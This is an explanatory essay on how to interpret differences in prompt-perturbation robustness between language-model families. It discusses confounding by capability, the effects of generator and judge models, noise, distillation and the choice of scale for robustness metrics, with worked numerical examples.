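# Family or capability: how to read robustness gaps between language-model families in prompt-perturbation studies

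## What prompt-perturbation studies measure and what can produce a gap between families

A prompt perturbation is a change to the text sent to a large language model that should not change the task or the right answer, such as a paraphrase, a typo, or a new way of numbering the answer options. Prompt-perturbation studies measure how such changes affect a model's performance. Many of them test models from several developers, and they often find that one developer's models are more robust than another's. That difference is hard to interpret because at least four different causes can produce it.

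### The standard study

Researchers first run several models on a benchmark, a set of questions with known answers. A model's score on the original wording is its clean score. The researchers then make altered versions of every prompt, run the same models again and score the new answers by the same rule. Each model's loss is the difference between the two scores, so a model that gets 80% of the original questions right and 76% of the paraphrased ones has lost 4 percentage points. Sensitivity is the size of that change, and robustness is low sensitivity.

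Some studies count changed answers instead of drops in accuracy, and the two measures can differ widely. *Same Question, Different Answers* (Faghih, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 models on paraphrased questions. On SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions, GPT-3.5's accuracy fell by only about 2 points, but its answers to 40% of the questions received different grades under different wordings. Changes between right and wrong cancel out in the average when they go in opposite directions, and a change from a wrong answer to no answer doesn't affect accuracy.

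*On Robustness and Reliability of Benchmark-Based Evaluation of LLMs* (Lunardi, Della Mea and colleagues, 2025) is a large and fairly clean example of the standard design. It used about 53,000 multiple-choice questions from six benchmarks. ARC-C, OpenBookQA and SciQ cover science, RACE covers reading comprehension, HellaSwag has models pick the right continuation of a scene, and MMLU covers 57 subjects. GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model, wrote five paraphrases of each question (it refused 31 of them). The answer options kept their wording and order, so only the question changed. The 34 models tested ranged from the tiny BLOOM-560M to Mistral Large, and their average scores on the original questions ranged from 24% to 87%. Every question had four options and the model had to pick a number, so scoring took no judgement.

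Lunardi and colleagues compared the original wording with the paraphrases by drawing 1,000 random mixes of each benchmark, with each question in one of its six wordings. They then checked where each model's score on the original wording fell relative to the middle half of its 1,000 mixed scores. The results on MMLU were very lopsided, with the original score above that band for 28 models, inside it for 5 and below it for 1. If the original wording were just one wording among six, we would expect about half the models to fall inside the band and the rest to split evenly above and below it.

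It counts only the direction of each change, though, so it gives little information about size. Each benchmark has thousands of questions, so the mixes probably all give nearly the same score, in which case even a small drop puts a model in the "worse" column. The average score over all models and benchmarks was about 59% on the original questions and 54% on paraphrases. This suggests a drop of around 5 points, but the estimate is rough because the two averages may not cover exactly the same questions.

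Paraphrasing the prompts mostly preserved the models' rankings. Lunardi and colleagues ranked the models by clean score and by median paraphrased score, then compared the two rankings using Kendall's tau, which is 1 when every pair of models keeps its order and −1 when every pair swaps. Tau was above 0.9 on all six benchmarks, so fewer than about one pair in twenty swapped.

Sclar, Choi and colleagues (2023) found in *Quantifying Language Models' Sensitivity to Spurious Features in Prompt Design* that formatting choices such as separators and capitalization could change the accuracy of LLaMA-2-13B by up to 76 points. Mizrahi, Kaplan and colleagues (2024) tested 20 models on 39 tasks with paraphrased instructions in *State of What Art?* and found that the ranking of the models often changed with the paraphrase.

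That last finding seems at odds with the stable rankings of 2025. The most likely reason is that the teams reworded different parts of the prompt. Mizrahi and colleagues changed the instruction template, the fixed text that surrounds every question in a task, so a wording that a model handles badly hurts it on all the questions. Lunardi and colleagues reworded each question separately, so wordings that hurt a model on some questions are offset by wordings that help it on others. Their models' scores also ranged from 24% to 87%, too far apart for losses of a few points to change the ranking. *Brittlebench* (Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2026) compared only six open-weight models (models whose parameters anyone can download), and a single kind of perturbation changed their ranking in 63% of cases.

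### Family, capability, generator, judge

A model family is a group of models that share central parts of their training, such as the data, the training methods, and the later tuning that turns a raw text predictor into an assistant. In practice, a family is usually one developer's named series, such as Meta's Llama or Alibaba's Qwen. The boundaries between families can be unclear. Llama-3.1-Nemotron-70B, one of the best models in the 2025 study, is a Llama model that Nvidia tuned further, so one could reasonably group it with either Meta's models or Nvidia's.

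Capability is how well a model performs, either on tasks in general or on the task at hand, and a study has to specify which. Capability is different from size. In Lunardi and colleagues' table of clean scores, Qwen2.5-7B averages 79% and Llama-3.1-8B 61%, although the two have nearly the same number of parameters.

The generator is the language model that writes the perturbed prompts. Not every study has one, since a short script can insert typos. The judge is the language model that scores the answers. Multiple-choice tests can do without a judge, but open-ended answers usually need one. For its open-ended tests, *ProSA* (Zhuo, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) used two versions of GPT-4 to rewrite the prompts and a third version to grade the responses of Llama, Qwen and InternLM models.

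### One gap, four explanations

Suppose a study reports the following results for two imaginary families.

| Model | Clean score | Perturbed score | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| A-small | 81 | 77 | 4 |
| A-medium | 87 | 84 | 3 |
| A-large | 93 | 91 | 2 |
| **Family A, average** | **87** | **84** | **3** |
| B-small | 58 | 46 | 12 |
| B-medium | 66 | 57 | 9 |
| B-large | 74 | 68 | 6 |
| **Family B, average** | **66** | **57** | **9** |

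Family A loses 3 points and family B loses 9. The 6-point difference is the raw family gap, meaning that it isn't adjusted for other differences between the models. This gap alone is not enough to conclude that A's developer trains more robust models.

Differences in training may explain a gap between families, because training can affect how sensitive a model is to phrasing. *Evaluating and Explaining Prompt Sensitivity of LLMs Using Interactions* (2026) compared raw models with their instruction-tuned versions and found that almost all the tuned versions were less sensitive on the science benchmark ARC. If one family's developer tunes on a wider range of phrasings than another's, one would expect a gap between the two families.

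But **capability** would explain the invented table just as well. Within each family the loss shrinks as the clean score rises, and all six models lie so close to a single falling curve that a reader who saw only the numbers would have no reason to guess there were two families. The table cannot rule out the recipe either. That would require the adjusted family gap, the difference that remains between equally capable models, and the table has no such models to compare because A's weakest model has a higher clean score than B's strongest.

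Real model sets have the same problem. In the 2025 study, the three Qwen models have an average clean score of 75%, while the four Llama models that Meta itself released average 60%. Any raw Qwen–Llama gap would therefore be confounded by a 15-point difference in capability. Lunardi and colleagues also found that accuracy and consistency of answers had a correlation of 0.79 among models above 15 billion parameters. Among smaller models the correlation was −0.51, since some weak models gave the same wrong answer whatever the wording. Part of any such correlation is arithmetic, because one measure is calculated from the other.

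The **generator or judge** may also produce the gap. If a model from family A wrote the paraphrases, their style may suit A's models, and a judge from family A may score A's models too leniently. Even a scoring rule that uses no language model can create a family gap, as Karmakar and Chatterjee (2026) found in their own pipeline in *What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses*. They asked five small models to reason step by step before answering ARC questions, but their scorer accepted an answer only if the output, or its last line, began with the right letter. Average accuracy fell from 80% to 14%, which is worse than guessing.

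Karmakar and Chatterjee then rescored the same outputs by searching for phrases such as "the correct answer is". Four of the models recovered to within 4 points of their baseline or passed it, while Qwen-2.5-7B remained 19 points below. When they instead had each model finish its existing reasoning with a single letter, Qwen's loss disappeared as well. The text search had scored Qwen's highly repetitive outputs incorrectly, so relying on it alone would have led them to report a large weakness that Qwen did not have.

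**Noise** can also produce a gap. Suppose B-medium answered 200 questions, and perturbation changed 30 answers from right to wrong and 12 from wrong to right. The net loss is 9 points, with a standard error of about 3, so another 200 questions of the same kind could plausibly have given a loss of 3 points or 15.

Adding questions reduces that error but not others. *Noise Floor Audit for Agent Benchmarks* (2026) ran three models repeatedly on identical prompts and then on reworded ones, with random sampling turned off. For Llama 3.1 8B, the typical variation between wordings was about 58 times the variation between identical reruns. At least in a setup like that one, then, the serious risk is the choice of rewordings. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (2026) adds that variance from the choice of prompt, judge and temperature (the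 setting that controls random sampling) does not shrink as researchers add test items, so even ten thousand questions would not reduce the error from testing only two instruction wordings.

The number of models matters in the same way. Three models are a small sample of a family, and many studies have fewer. Karmakar and Chatterjee found that their two Qwen models were among the most stable on one benchmark and their two Gemma models among the most brittle on another. They declined to call this a family effect because, with only one or two models per family, they could not separate the effect of family from that of the training recipe or of which models they happened to pick.

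Several of these explanations can hold at once. A 6-point gap could include 3 points from capability, 2 from the training recipe and 1 from a generator that favors one family, plus noise.

### Why the cause matters

Someone choosing between two specific models has little need to know whether recipe or capability explains the gap. If A-large scores 91% on realistic messy prompts and B-large scores 68%, A-large is the better choice whichever of the two explains the gap. The other two explanations matter much more, because a gap that comes from the generator, the judge or an unlucky sample may not exist for the buyer's own users. The split between recipe and capability becomes relevant when the buyer generalises from the tested models to others, for instance by assuming that a small A model must be robust because the large one is.

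Sensitivity may also be irrelevant to some uses of a model. Mizrahi and colleagues argue that different users need different measures. On a rhyming task, Falcon-Instruct-7B reached 74% accuracy with its best instruction but averaged 17% across all of them. That low average is acceptable for a company that embeds one well-tested instruction in its product, but not for a public chatbot, whose users write their own prompts.

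Whether a gap will close depends on its cause. If B's models lose more because they are weaker, the gap should narrow as B catches up, but if something in B's recipe is the cause, the gap could last through several generations of better models. The evidence on size, which is only a stand-in for capability, is mixed. *Evaluating and Explaining Prompt Sensitivity of LLMs Using Interactions* reports that sensitivity falls steadily with size within a model series, but Zhuo and colleagues found that Qwen1.5 chat models of very different sizes, up to 72 billion parameters, were about equally sensitive.

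Misreading a gap probably does the most damage when people attribute it to a training method, since other developers may copy the method. In *LANTERN*, Kodavali and Singh (2026) tested a dozen open models and saw the largest loss from typos on MMLU, 10.6%, in Microsoft's Phi-3.5-mini. They suggest that the likely reason is its reliance on synthetic and filtered training data. This is a sensible guess, but Phi differs from the other models in many ways besides its data, and the experiment did not vary the data alone.

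*Moral Susceptibility and Robustness under Persona Role-Play in Large Language Models* (2025) has a much stronger statistical result from a somewhat different test, in which models answer while playing a character. Family membership accounted for 96% of the variation in log robustness across 15 models from six families. Chance alone would give about 36% with that many models and families, so noise is not a good explanation. Partly because model size had no effect, the paper concludes that post-training (the tuning stage) mainly determines robustness. But models in a family share much besides post-training, and capability could still matter even if size does not.

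A study can attribute an effect to a training method much more directly if it starts from the same base models and changes only the training. *Prompt-agnostic Language Models* (Sadrieh, 2026) did this with four models from two families. When a model trains on several phrasings of one question, each phrasing produces its own update to the model's parameters. For 57% of the trainable parameters, at least two phrasings pushed in opposite directions, and ordinary averaging cancelled about a fifth of the total update. Two methods that resolve these conflicts before the update nearly halved the variation between phrasings in fully fine-tuned models, with little loss of accuracy. The competing methods improved accuracy but did not reliably reduce that variation.

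## Stating the family comparison and measuring capability

People who ask whether a robustness gap is "due to the family" may be asking how large the raw gap is, how large it is between equally capable models, or whether some part of a developer's training causes it. The answers can differ even for the same models, so researchers should decide which question they are asking before they choose models or collect data.

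### Three questions

A buyer wants to know the raw gap, which is 6 points in the invented table above. Calculating it requires no theory of causes, but the result depends on which models go into the average. For a buyer choosing between two particular models, the gap is 2 points between A-small and B-large but 10 points between A-large and B-small.

The adjusted gap matters to someone who wants to predict the behavior of an untested model. If it is zero, the developer's name adds nothing to the prediction once the model's capability is known. With S for sensitivity, F for family, C for capability and E for an average, the two gaps are:

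$$\text{raw gap} = E[S \mid F=B] - E[S \mid F=A]$$

$$\text{adjusted gap at } c = E[S \mid F=B, C=c] - E[S \mid F=A, C=c]$$

The adjusted gap can vary with capability c. For example, family B might lose 3 points more than family A among weak models but no more among strong ones.

A developer usually wants to know whether B's models would lose less if B changed some part of its training. *Validity Threats for Foundation Model Research* (König, Pawelczyk and colleagues, 2026) sets out how to state such causal questions. It defines the training recipe as everything controllable about training, from the architecture and data to the random seeds. For a given recipe, the effect of a change is the expected outcome with the change minus the expected outcome without it.

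Switching families is not a change of this kind, because going from Llama to Claude changes a huge number of decisions at once. Even from a perfectly measured gap, Meta couldn't tell which of them to copy. Meta could use the answer to a question like whether Llama models would lose less if it tuned them on ten phrasings of every question. Sadrieh's experiment answered a question of that type.

### How recipe, capability and release date are connected

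The training recipe may affect robustness directly, for instance by exposing a model to odd phrasings. It also makes the model more or less capable, and capability may in turn affect robustness.

Suppose B's developer adds a large set of varied instructions to its tuning data. The models get better at the task, which reduces their loss under rewording by 3 points. They also get used to unusual phrasings, which reduces it by 1 more point at any level of capability. B's users get the full 4-point improvement, but a comparison at equal capability would show only 1 point, because it matches the improved models with equally capable rivals. The adjustment removes the other 3 points, even though they are a real effect of the training. So an adjusted gap of zero doesn't show that training is irrelevant to robustness, because training could have a large effect that works entirely through capability.

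The adjusted gap may also differ from the direct effect, since equally capable models can differ in other ways. If A's recipe is more efficient than B's, an A model and a B model that both score 70% probably had different amounts of training compute. The adjusted gap then includes any effect of compute itself on sensitivity. Differences in efficiency can be very large. Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, estimated that DeepSeek gets 2.3 times as much out of its compute as small developers do, and Microsoft about 60 times as much.

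Release date influences both the recipe and capability. König and colleagues treat calendar time as a prominent confounder, a common cause that makes two things move together even if neither affects the other. In their example, newer families need much less compute to reach a given benchmark score. Better architectures could explain this, but developers have also increasingly tuned their training data toward benchmark tasks.

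A later release date could make models look more or less robust. Newer models may have had more varied tuning, which should make them less sensitive to prompt wording. But if they were also trained on text close to the benchmark's wording, their clean scores will rise more than their scores on paraphrases, and they will look more sensitive. A study that tests one family's 2023 models and another's 2025 models can't separate these effects from the effect of family. Comparing models released within a few months of each other helps. Unlike capability, release date is not a result of the recipe, so holding it fixed removes none of the recipe's effect.

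Comparing families while holding several things fixed requires models from each family that match on all of them. König and colleagues call this requirement conditional positivity, which means that every option under comparison has to occur within every group of otherwise similar cases. The invented table doesn't meet this requirement because the two families' clean scores don't overlap, so any adjusted gap computed from it would be an extrapolation.

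A causal claim also needs **exchangeability**, which here means that whether a developer made a given training choice is unrelated to how sensitive the model would be with or without it. If the developers who tune on many phrasings also clean their data most carefully, the benefit of clean data will look like a benefit of many phrasings. König and colleagues stress that observational data alone cannot test this assumption. Researchers can adjust only for confounders they can observe, and developers often keep their data mix secret even when they publish the model's weights. The raw and adjusted gaps don't need exchangeability as long as the study presents them as descriptions.

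König and colleagues cite evidence that some labs try many variants of a model privately and publish the one with the best score. Part of that score may be luck with the benchmark's exact wording, and paraphrasing would remove that luck. A developer that tried 20 variants could therefore look less robust than one that tried 2, even if their training methods were equally good.

Finally, the same change may have different effects in different families. Tuning on varied phrasings might help a family whose earlier tuning was narrow and do nothing for one already tuned on them. Pooling many families gives an average effect that may be wrong for each one. Estimating each family's effect separately takes more models per family than most studies have.

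### What counts as one family

König and colleagues also define a family by the central parts of a shared recipe, but this definition leaves open which parts are central. For a robustness study, they should be the parts that affect how a model reacts to wording, and identifying them is one of the study's main aims.

Distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one, can make a model's family ambiguous. DeepSeek distilled its reasoning model R1 into several Qwen and Llama models. These models started from other developers' weights but were trained on R1's outputs, so one could defend putting them in either family.

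Wu, Zhao and Chen (2026) offer some evidence in *TokenPrint* about what makes models alike. They gave 32 open-weight models 250 fixed prompts and recorded the 20 next tokens (words or word fragments) that each model's late layers ranked highest. They scored similarity as the fraction of these tokens that two models share, minus the overlap expected from vocabulary alone.

| Relationship between two models | Similarity |
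|---|---|
| Identical training data, no shared weights | 0.35 |
| Fine-tuned model and its base | 0.33 |
| Same lineage group, different size | 0.28 |
| Same developer, next generation | 0.25 |
| No documented relationship | 0.17 |

The top two rows are each based on three pairs of models, but the shared-data result also held in a further check with models that other organizations had trained on the same corpus. Successive generations from one developer are more similar than unrelated models, but the increase is only about half that for a fine-tuned model and its base. Pooling Llama 2 with Llama 3, for example, therefore calls for caution.

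For all five R1 distillations in the test, the true base model ranked first or second among 33 candidates, so its influence was still detectable after distillation. I expect the method favors that result somewhat, because it used raw text prompts and the effects of later training show most in chat format. Two models with similar next-token predictions may still differ in how sensitive they are to rewording.

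How similarly two models behave also does not always indicate whether they share weights. *Training Leaves Traces* (2026) describes a test on model weights that separates a checkpoint's descendants from models that only learned from its outputs. *Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference* (2025) reports that models trained independently on similar data can behave more alike than a model and its derivative.

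Distillation across company lines may be common. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) alleges that DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax drew over 16 million exchanges from Claude through fraudulent accounts. It attributes about 13 million of these to MiniMax and only about 150,000 to DeepSeek. *Anthropic Accuses Alibaba of Extracting 28M Claude Responses* (Ofonagoro, 2026) reports that Anthropic later accused operators linked to Alibaba, which makes Qwen, of extracting 28 million responses. *OpenAI accuses top Chinese lab of distilling models* (Ruberry, 2026) reports a similar accusation by OpenAI against Moonshot. These accusations come from competitors, and they don't show whether distillation transfers robustness along with skills.

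If Qwen did learn partly from Claude, the two families are not independent. A change to Claude's training could also alter later Qwen models, and the gap between the families would then understate the change's effect. This violates the assumption of no interference in König and colleagues' framework, which is that each model's outcome depends only on its own treatment.

A study can handle most of this by listing each model's developer, base checkpoint, known teachers and release date, then computing the gap under more than one grouping. If a Qwen–Llama gap disappears when the R1 distillations are excluded, it is weak evidence of a difference between the two families.

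### Clean score, general index or model size

The adjusted gap requires a measure of capability. The obvious choice is the clean score, which measures performance on the same task, but the loss is calculated from that score, so any error in it also enters the loss. Suppose lucky guesses on the original wording raise B-medium's clean score from 66% to 69%, while its perturbed score stays at 57%. Its measured loss grows from 9 points to 12, and B-medium looks both more capable and more sensitive than it is. This shared error distorts any regression of loss on clean score.

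A general index largely avoids that problem because its scores come from other tests. The Epoch Capabilities Index, from the research organization Epoch AI, merges dozens of benchmarks. Epoch AI's *Methodology* gives the formula, in which σ is the S-shaped logistic function:

$$\text{expected score of model } m \text{ on benchmark } b = \sigma(\alpha_b[C_m - D_b])$$

Here C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and α is how sharply scores rise with capability. A model whose capability equals the difficulty should score 50%. The scale is arbitrary, with Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. The fit uses only benchmark scores, not developer, date or compute. It gives a 90% interval for each model.

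The index assumes that one number can describe a model. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), who introduced the method in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, say this is false but adopt it for simplicity. In their data, Claude models did better than predicted on a coding benchmark, and several did worse than predicted on a multimodal one. Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* found that a single general dimension captures about half the variance in benchmark scores. Scores on a second dimension, of borderline statistical significance, rise with performance on agentic tasks (multi-step work with tools) and fall with performance on vision and some hard math. The models that score highest on it are all Claude models.

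This is a particular problem for family comparisons. A Claude model is probably better at coding than a rival with the same index value, so it may lose less performance when coding prompts are perturbed for that reason alone. The analysis would then record a difference in task capability as a family effect. On a vision task, the error would make the Claude model look less robust instead.

How well the index predicts performance on a given task also depends on the range of models compared. Epoch AI's *Benchmark correlations* reports a median rank correlation of 0.73 between pairs of benchmarks, with 0.79 within a category and 0.68 across categories. But Epoch AI's *Benchmark scores are well correlated* notes that correlations are higher when the models span many years, since models released years apart differ on almost any task. The index is likely a weaker guide among models of the same age,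 which are the ones a careful study would compare.

The index covers only models with at least four usable benchmark scores, which may exclude many of the small open models that perturbation studies often test. Epoch AI's *FAQ* adds that developers can optimize for benchmarks. It also notes that a model's value may change as new data come in, so researchers should record the date they took the numbers.

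Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* describes version 5.0.1 of the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index as a weighted average of nine evaluations, with a quarter of the weight each on knowledge work, coding, science and general tasks. Much of the index consists of long tasks with tools, which differ greatly from multiple-choice science questions. Language models help score evaluations that carry at least 45% of the weight. For one of these, Artificial Analysis uses panels of Claude, GPT and Gemini judges to reduce bias toward a judge's own family. Any remaining bias would affect the capability measure.

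Both indexes give values for a model at particular settings. If a study uses the value for a model with extended reasoning but runs the model with reasoning off, it tests a weaker system than the one in the index.

Parameter count has no sampling noise and doesn't depend on the test questions. But developers routinely keep it secret for proprietary models, as König and colleagues point out, and it is a poor measure of capability. Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B, for example, are similar in size but had very different clean scores. Training compute, which combines size with the amount of training text, is little better. Mertens and colleagues analyzed 809 models and found that compute explained 32% of the variation in scores on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU. Even after they accounted for developer and release period, a model at the 90th percentile of efficiency got 41 times as much from its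 compute as one at the 10th.

Still, holding compute fixed is the right choice when a developer with a set budget wants to know which recipe gives the most robust model for the money. That comparison should include the robustness gains that come through capability.

### What an ability estimate assumes about wording

All of these measures except size rest on benchmark scores, and a benchmark usually has one wording per question. Jo and Wilson (2026), in *Position*, argue that a score is therefore evidence of capability only under some theory of how the two are related. Their simplest model is:

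$$\phi_i = \theta_i + s(x_i) + \epsilon_i$$

The observed score φ on question i is the sum of the model's true score θ, a shift s that depends on the wording x, and random noise ε. Recovering θ requires assuming that the shifts average to zero over all natural wordings of the question. Without that assumption, a true score of 70% with a favorable shift of 5 points cannot be distinguished from a true score of 75% with no shift.

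The loss in a perturbation study is the clean score minus the average perturbed score, so θ cancels, leaving only the difference between the shifts, plus noise. If the perturbed wordings are a fair sample, their shifts average out and the loss is the shift from the original wording. The clean score is then true ability plus the loss. The clean score and the loss therefore share more than chance errors, and adding questions won't remove this overlap if the same people wrote them all in the same style.

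On this theory, the perturbed score is the best estimate of ability in the invented table. Families A and B then differ in ability by 27 points, compared with 21 points on the clean scores. Someone who thinks the original wording is the fair test and the paraphrases damage the questions would use the 21-point gap instead. The scores alone are not enough to determine which view is right.

Jo and Wilson compared scores on the original prompt wording with average scores across wordings, using seven small Llama, Qwen and Gemma models on eight tasks. The original score differed from the average by up to 15 points, and the direction varied with the model and the task. On a rhyming task, the original wording gave Llama-3B a score below its average and gave Qwen-7B and Gemma-4B scores above theirs. On a test of causal judgment, a smaller Qwen model scored higher than Qwen-7B with the original wording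 but lower when scores were averaged over 20 wordings. That test has only 146 questions, so some of the reversal could be noise.

These results differ from those of Lunardi and colleagues, who found that nearly all the models they tested did better on the original wording. Perhaps many models had seen those benchmarks in training, or perhaps GPT-4o mini's paraphrases were slightly worse questions. If the paraphrases were worse, the shifts wouldn't average to zero, and the perturbed score would understate ability.

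Epoch AI's formula has no term for wording either. If a benchmark's wording shifts scores in favor of one family, the shift is partly counted as capability, though it should matter less for models with scores on many benchmarks. The best available capability measure for the adjusted gap is probably accuracy on separate questions of the same kind, averaged over several wordings that the perturbation test doesn't use. This takes more work than looking up an index value, but it matches the task and uses none of the answers used to calculate the loss.

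## Choosing a robustness measure that does not just restate the score

A study also needs a measure of sensitivity, and the choice of measure can determine which family appears more robust. Most of the common measures depend on the clean score, so a difference in capability can easily look like a difference in robustness.

### The scale can decide the winner

Write p for the clean score and q for the perturbed score, both as fractions. Three simple measures compare them:

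$$\text{absolute drop} = p - q \qquad\quad \text{relative drop} = \frac{p-q}{p}$$

$$\text{change in log-odds} = \ln\frac{p}{1-p} - \ln\frac{q}{1-q}$$

The fraction p/(1−p) is the odds of a right answer, so a model that gets 90% right has odds of 9 to 1. Taking the logarithm of the odds stretches the scale near 0% and 100%, where only a few percentage points remain before the limit.

Suppose perturbation takes model A from 90% to 85% and model B from 60% to 50%.

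| Measure | Model A | Model B | Sturdier model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Absolute drop | 5 points | 10 points | A |
| Relative drop | 5.6% | 16.7% | A |
| Change in log-odds | 0.46 | 0.41 | B |

B lost twice as many points as A but is more robust in log-odds, because log-odds also reflect the proportional increase in errors. A's error rate rose by half, from 10% to 15%, while B's rose by a quarter, from 40% to 50%.

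The right scale depends on what the perturbation does. If it makes one question in twenty unanswerable, every model loses a twentieth of its right answers, so the relative drop is the same for all. If it makes every question slightly harder, the log-odds fall by the same amount for all, at least under the logistic formula behind the Epoch Capabilities Index. Most typos and paraphrases seem closer to the second case, since the questions stay answerable. The absolute drop is useful in practice because it measures how many extra failures a user will see.

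The next table shows the other two measures when a perturbation adds the same difficulty for every model, lowering each model's log-odds by 0.4.

| Clean score | Perturbed score | Absolute drop | Relative drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 92.7% | 2.3 points | 2.4% |
| 80% | 72.8% | 7.2 points | 9.0% |
| 60% | 50.1% | 9.9 points | 16.4% |
| 30% | 22.3% | 7.7 points | 25.6% |

Someone who looked only at absolute drops would call the 95% model four times as robust as the 60% model.

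The relative drop has further problems when researchers calculate it for each question and then average the results, as some earlier work did. Ackerman, Rabinovich and colleagues (2024), in *A Novel Metric for Measuring the Robustness of Large Language Models*, point out that it is lopsided, because a rise from 0.1 to 0.8 counts as −700% but the reverse fall counts as only 87.5%. It is also undefined when a model fails the original question and passes some of the variants, and studies usually leave such questions out.

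That omission can make a model look sensitive to wording when it isn't. If a model has a 60% chance of getting any wording right, independently each time, perturbation has no effect on it. But it will still fail about 40% of the variants of questions it originally got right. Because the questions on which it improved are left out, its average relative drop is about 40%, the same as its error rate. For a model with a 90% chance, both would be about 10%.

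Ackerman and colleagues propose Cohen's h instead, a standard measure of the difference between two proportions:

$$h = 2\arcsin\sqrt{q} - 2\arcsin\sqrt{p}$$

It is symmetric and works at zero, but it doesn't settle the question of scale. In the example, its size is 0.15 for A and 0.20 for B, so A is again more robust.

### Floors, ceilings and guessing

A model that fails nearly every question has few right answers to lose (a floor effect), while one that passes nearly every question may do so by a wide enough margin that a mild perturbation rarely causes a failure (a ceiling effect).

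Both seem to be present in the results of Ackerman and colleagues, who tested seven models. Besides the net change, they calculated the average absolute change per question, measured as h divided by π. On PopQA, a set of factual questions, clean scores ran from 13% to 39%, and this average rose almost in step with them, from 0.06 to 0.16. On BoolQ, which asks yes-or-no questions about a passage, clean scores ran from 81% to 97%, and the average fell from 0.11 to 0.04 as they rose. The least sensitive models were therefore among the weakest on PopQA, the harder test, and among the strongest on BoolQ. A ranking of families that pooled the two tests would mostly reflect how far their clean scores were from 50%.

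*Robustness as an Emergent Property of Task Performance* (Ashury-Tahan, Gera and colleagues, 2026), which argues that performance accounts for most of robustness, includes a more extreme case. On FinQA, a test of reasoning about financial tables, Llama 3.1 8B had the highest robustness score of 14 models, 0.63, but its accuracy was 4%.

In multiple-choice tests, the floor is the score from guessing, which is 0.25 with four options. A standard correction replaces the score p with (p − 0.25)/0.75. If A and B took such a test, their changes in log-odds after this correction would be 0.49 and 0.56, so A would be the more robust model after all.

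The same thing happens with real data. Romanou and colleagues report that typos lowered Qwen-32B's average on six multiple-choice benchmarks from 81.5% to 74.0%, and Llama 3.1 8B's from 43.5% to 34.2%. Llama's drop is larger in points (9.3 against 7.5) but smaller in log-odds (0.39 against 0.44). If we correct for guessing, assuming four options per question, Llama's log-odds drop becomes much larger than Qwen's (0.85 against 0.49). The correction assumes that a model's guesses are spread evenly across the options, which is doubtful for models that favor certain letters. But ignoring guessing is probably worse when one model scores close to chance.

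Log-odds are also very noisy near the ceiling. On a test of 100 questions, going from 99 right to 98 changes the log-odds by 0.70, while going from 60 to 59 changes them by 0.04. Fitting a regression to the individual right and wrong answers is therefore better than converting two percentages. *Prompt Robustness Is Task-Dependent* (2026) fitted such a regression, a binomial one, for each model on each dataset, and the type of prompt had a statistically significant effect in every case. On ARC, the test statistic was 281 for Llama and 504 for Mistral. These values measure the strength of the evidence that an effect exists, and they grow with the number of questions, so they can't replace an estimate of the effect's size.

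### Answer consistency

Some researchers avoid accuracy altogether and count how often the answer stays the same. Ashury-Tahan and colleagues use a strict version:

$$\text{consistency} = \frac{\text{questions with the same answer on all } K \text{ variants}}{\text{all questions}}$$

The strict count needs no answer key, but it still depends heavily on accuracy. If answers to the K variants were independent, a model with accuracy p would be right on all of them with probability $p^K$. With 24 variants, that probability is 0.29 at 95% accuracy and under 0.01 at 80%. The strict count also can never rise as researchers add variants, so scores from studies with different K are not comparable.

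Ashury-Tahan and colleagues compare their results with this independence baseline. On IMDB, a test of whether a film review is positive, the models' consistency was between 81% and 94%, and the baseline was between 33% and 54%. These results rule out pure chance, but that is a weak test. A model that always gets the same 80% of questions right and gives the same wrong answers to the rest would have perfect consistency, and any model that is more accurate on some questions than others will beat the baseline to some extent. So the distance above the baseline partly measures how much the questions differ in difficulty.

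Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, tried to make consistency independent of accuracy. They ran each task five times without changing it, took the share of successes $\hat p$, and scored the task as $(2\hat p - 1)^2$. A model that always passes the same 60% of tasks and fails the rest gets a perfect 1. But the score still depends partly on accuracy. A model with an average accuracy of 95% can't score below 0.81, however its failures are distributed across tasks, while a model with 70% can score as low as 0.16. Using only five runs also inflates the scores of erratic models, because a model with a 50% chance of passing each run would average 0.2 instead of 0.

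To measure robustness to rewording, Rabanser and colleagues divide accuracy on paraphrases by accuracy on the original instructions and cap the result at 1. The cap removes chance gains but not chance losses, which lowers the average score. If chance typically moves the difference between the two accuracies by 4 points, a model with 70% accuracy that is unaffected by rewording would average about 0.98.

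### Spread and the noise floor

Spread is the score on the best variant minus the score on the worst. It is easy to understand and suits a user who fears an unlucky wording, but chance can inflate it a lot. With 100 questions, five variants and independent answers, chance alone gives an expected spread of about 11 points at 70% accuracy and 5 points at 95%. With ten variants, the expected spread at 70% accuracy rises to about 14 points. A weaker family would thus look more sensitive even if neither family reacted to wording. The standard deviation across variants doesn't keep growing as variants are added, but it depends on accuracy in the same way.

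In practice, chance usually produces less spread than this, because many of a model's answers never change. The only way to measure the spread from chance is to run the unchanged prompts repeatedly. The variation between those runs is the noise floor, and only variation above it is evidence of sensitivity to wording.

Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, gives the arithmetic. With A for the score on one answer, x for the question and ε for the randomness of a single run:

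$$\text{Var}(A) = \text{Var}_x(E_\epsilon[A]) + E_x[\text{Var}_\epsilon(A)]$$

The last term is the average variance between reruns of the same question. Dividing it by the number of questions and taking the square root gives the standard error that reruns alone would produce.

When a test is run five times, researchers can estimate that term by calculating the variance for each question across the runs and then averaging. This uses the data far better than the more obvious method of measuring how much the five totals differ, because five totals contain little information. In a simulation by Wang with 100 questions and five runs, the variance of the estimate based on totals was about 500 times that of the per-question estimate.

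Averaging over repeated runs and comparing scores question by question also make smaller effects detectable. On HumanEval, a coding test with 164 problems, Wang calculates that two models' scores must differ by about 11 points to be statistically significant if the analysis ignores that both models answered the same questions. With pairing and averaging, 2 to 4 points are enough. Both methods can also help detect smaller differences between one model's clean and perturbed scores.

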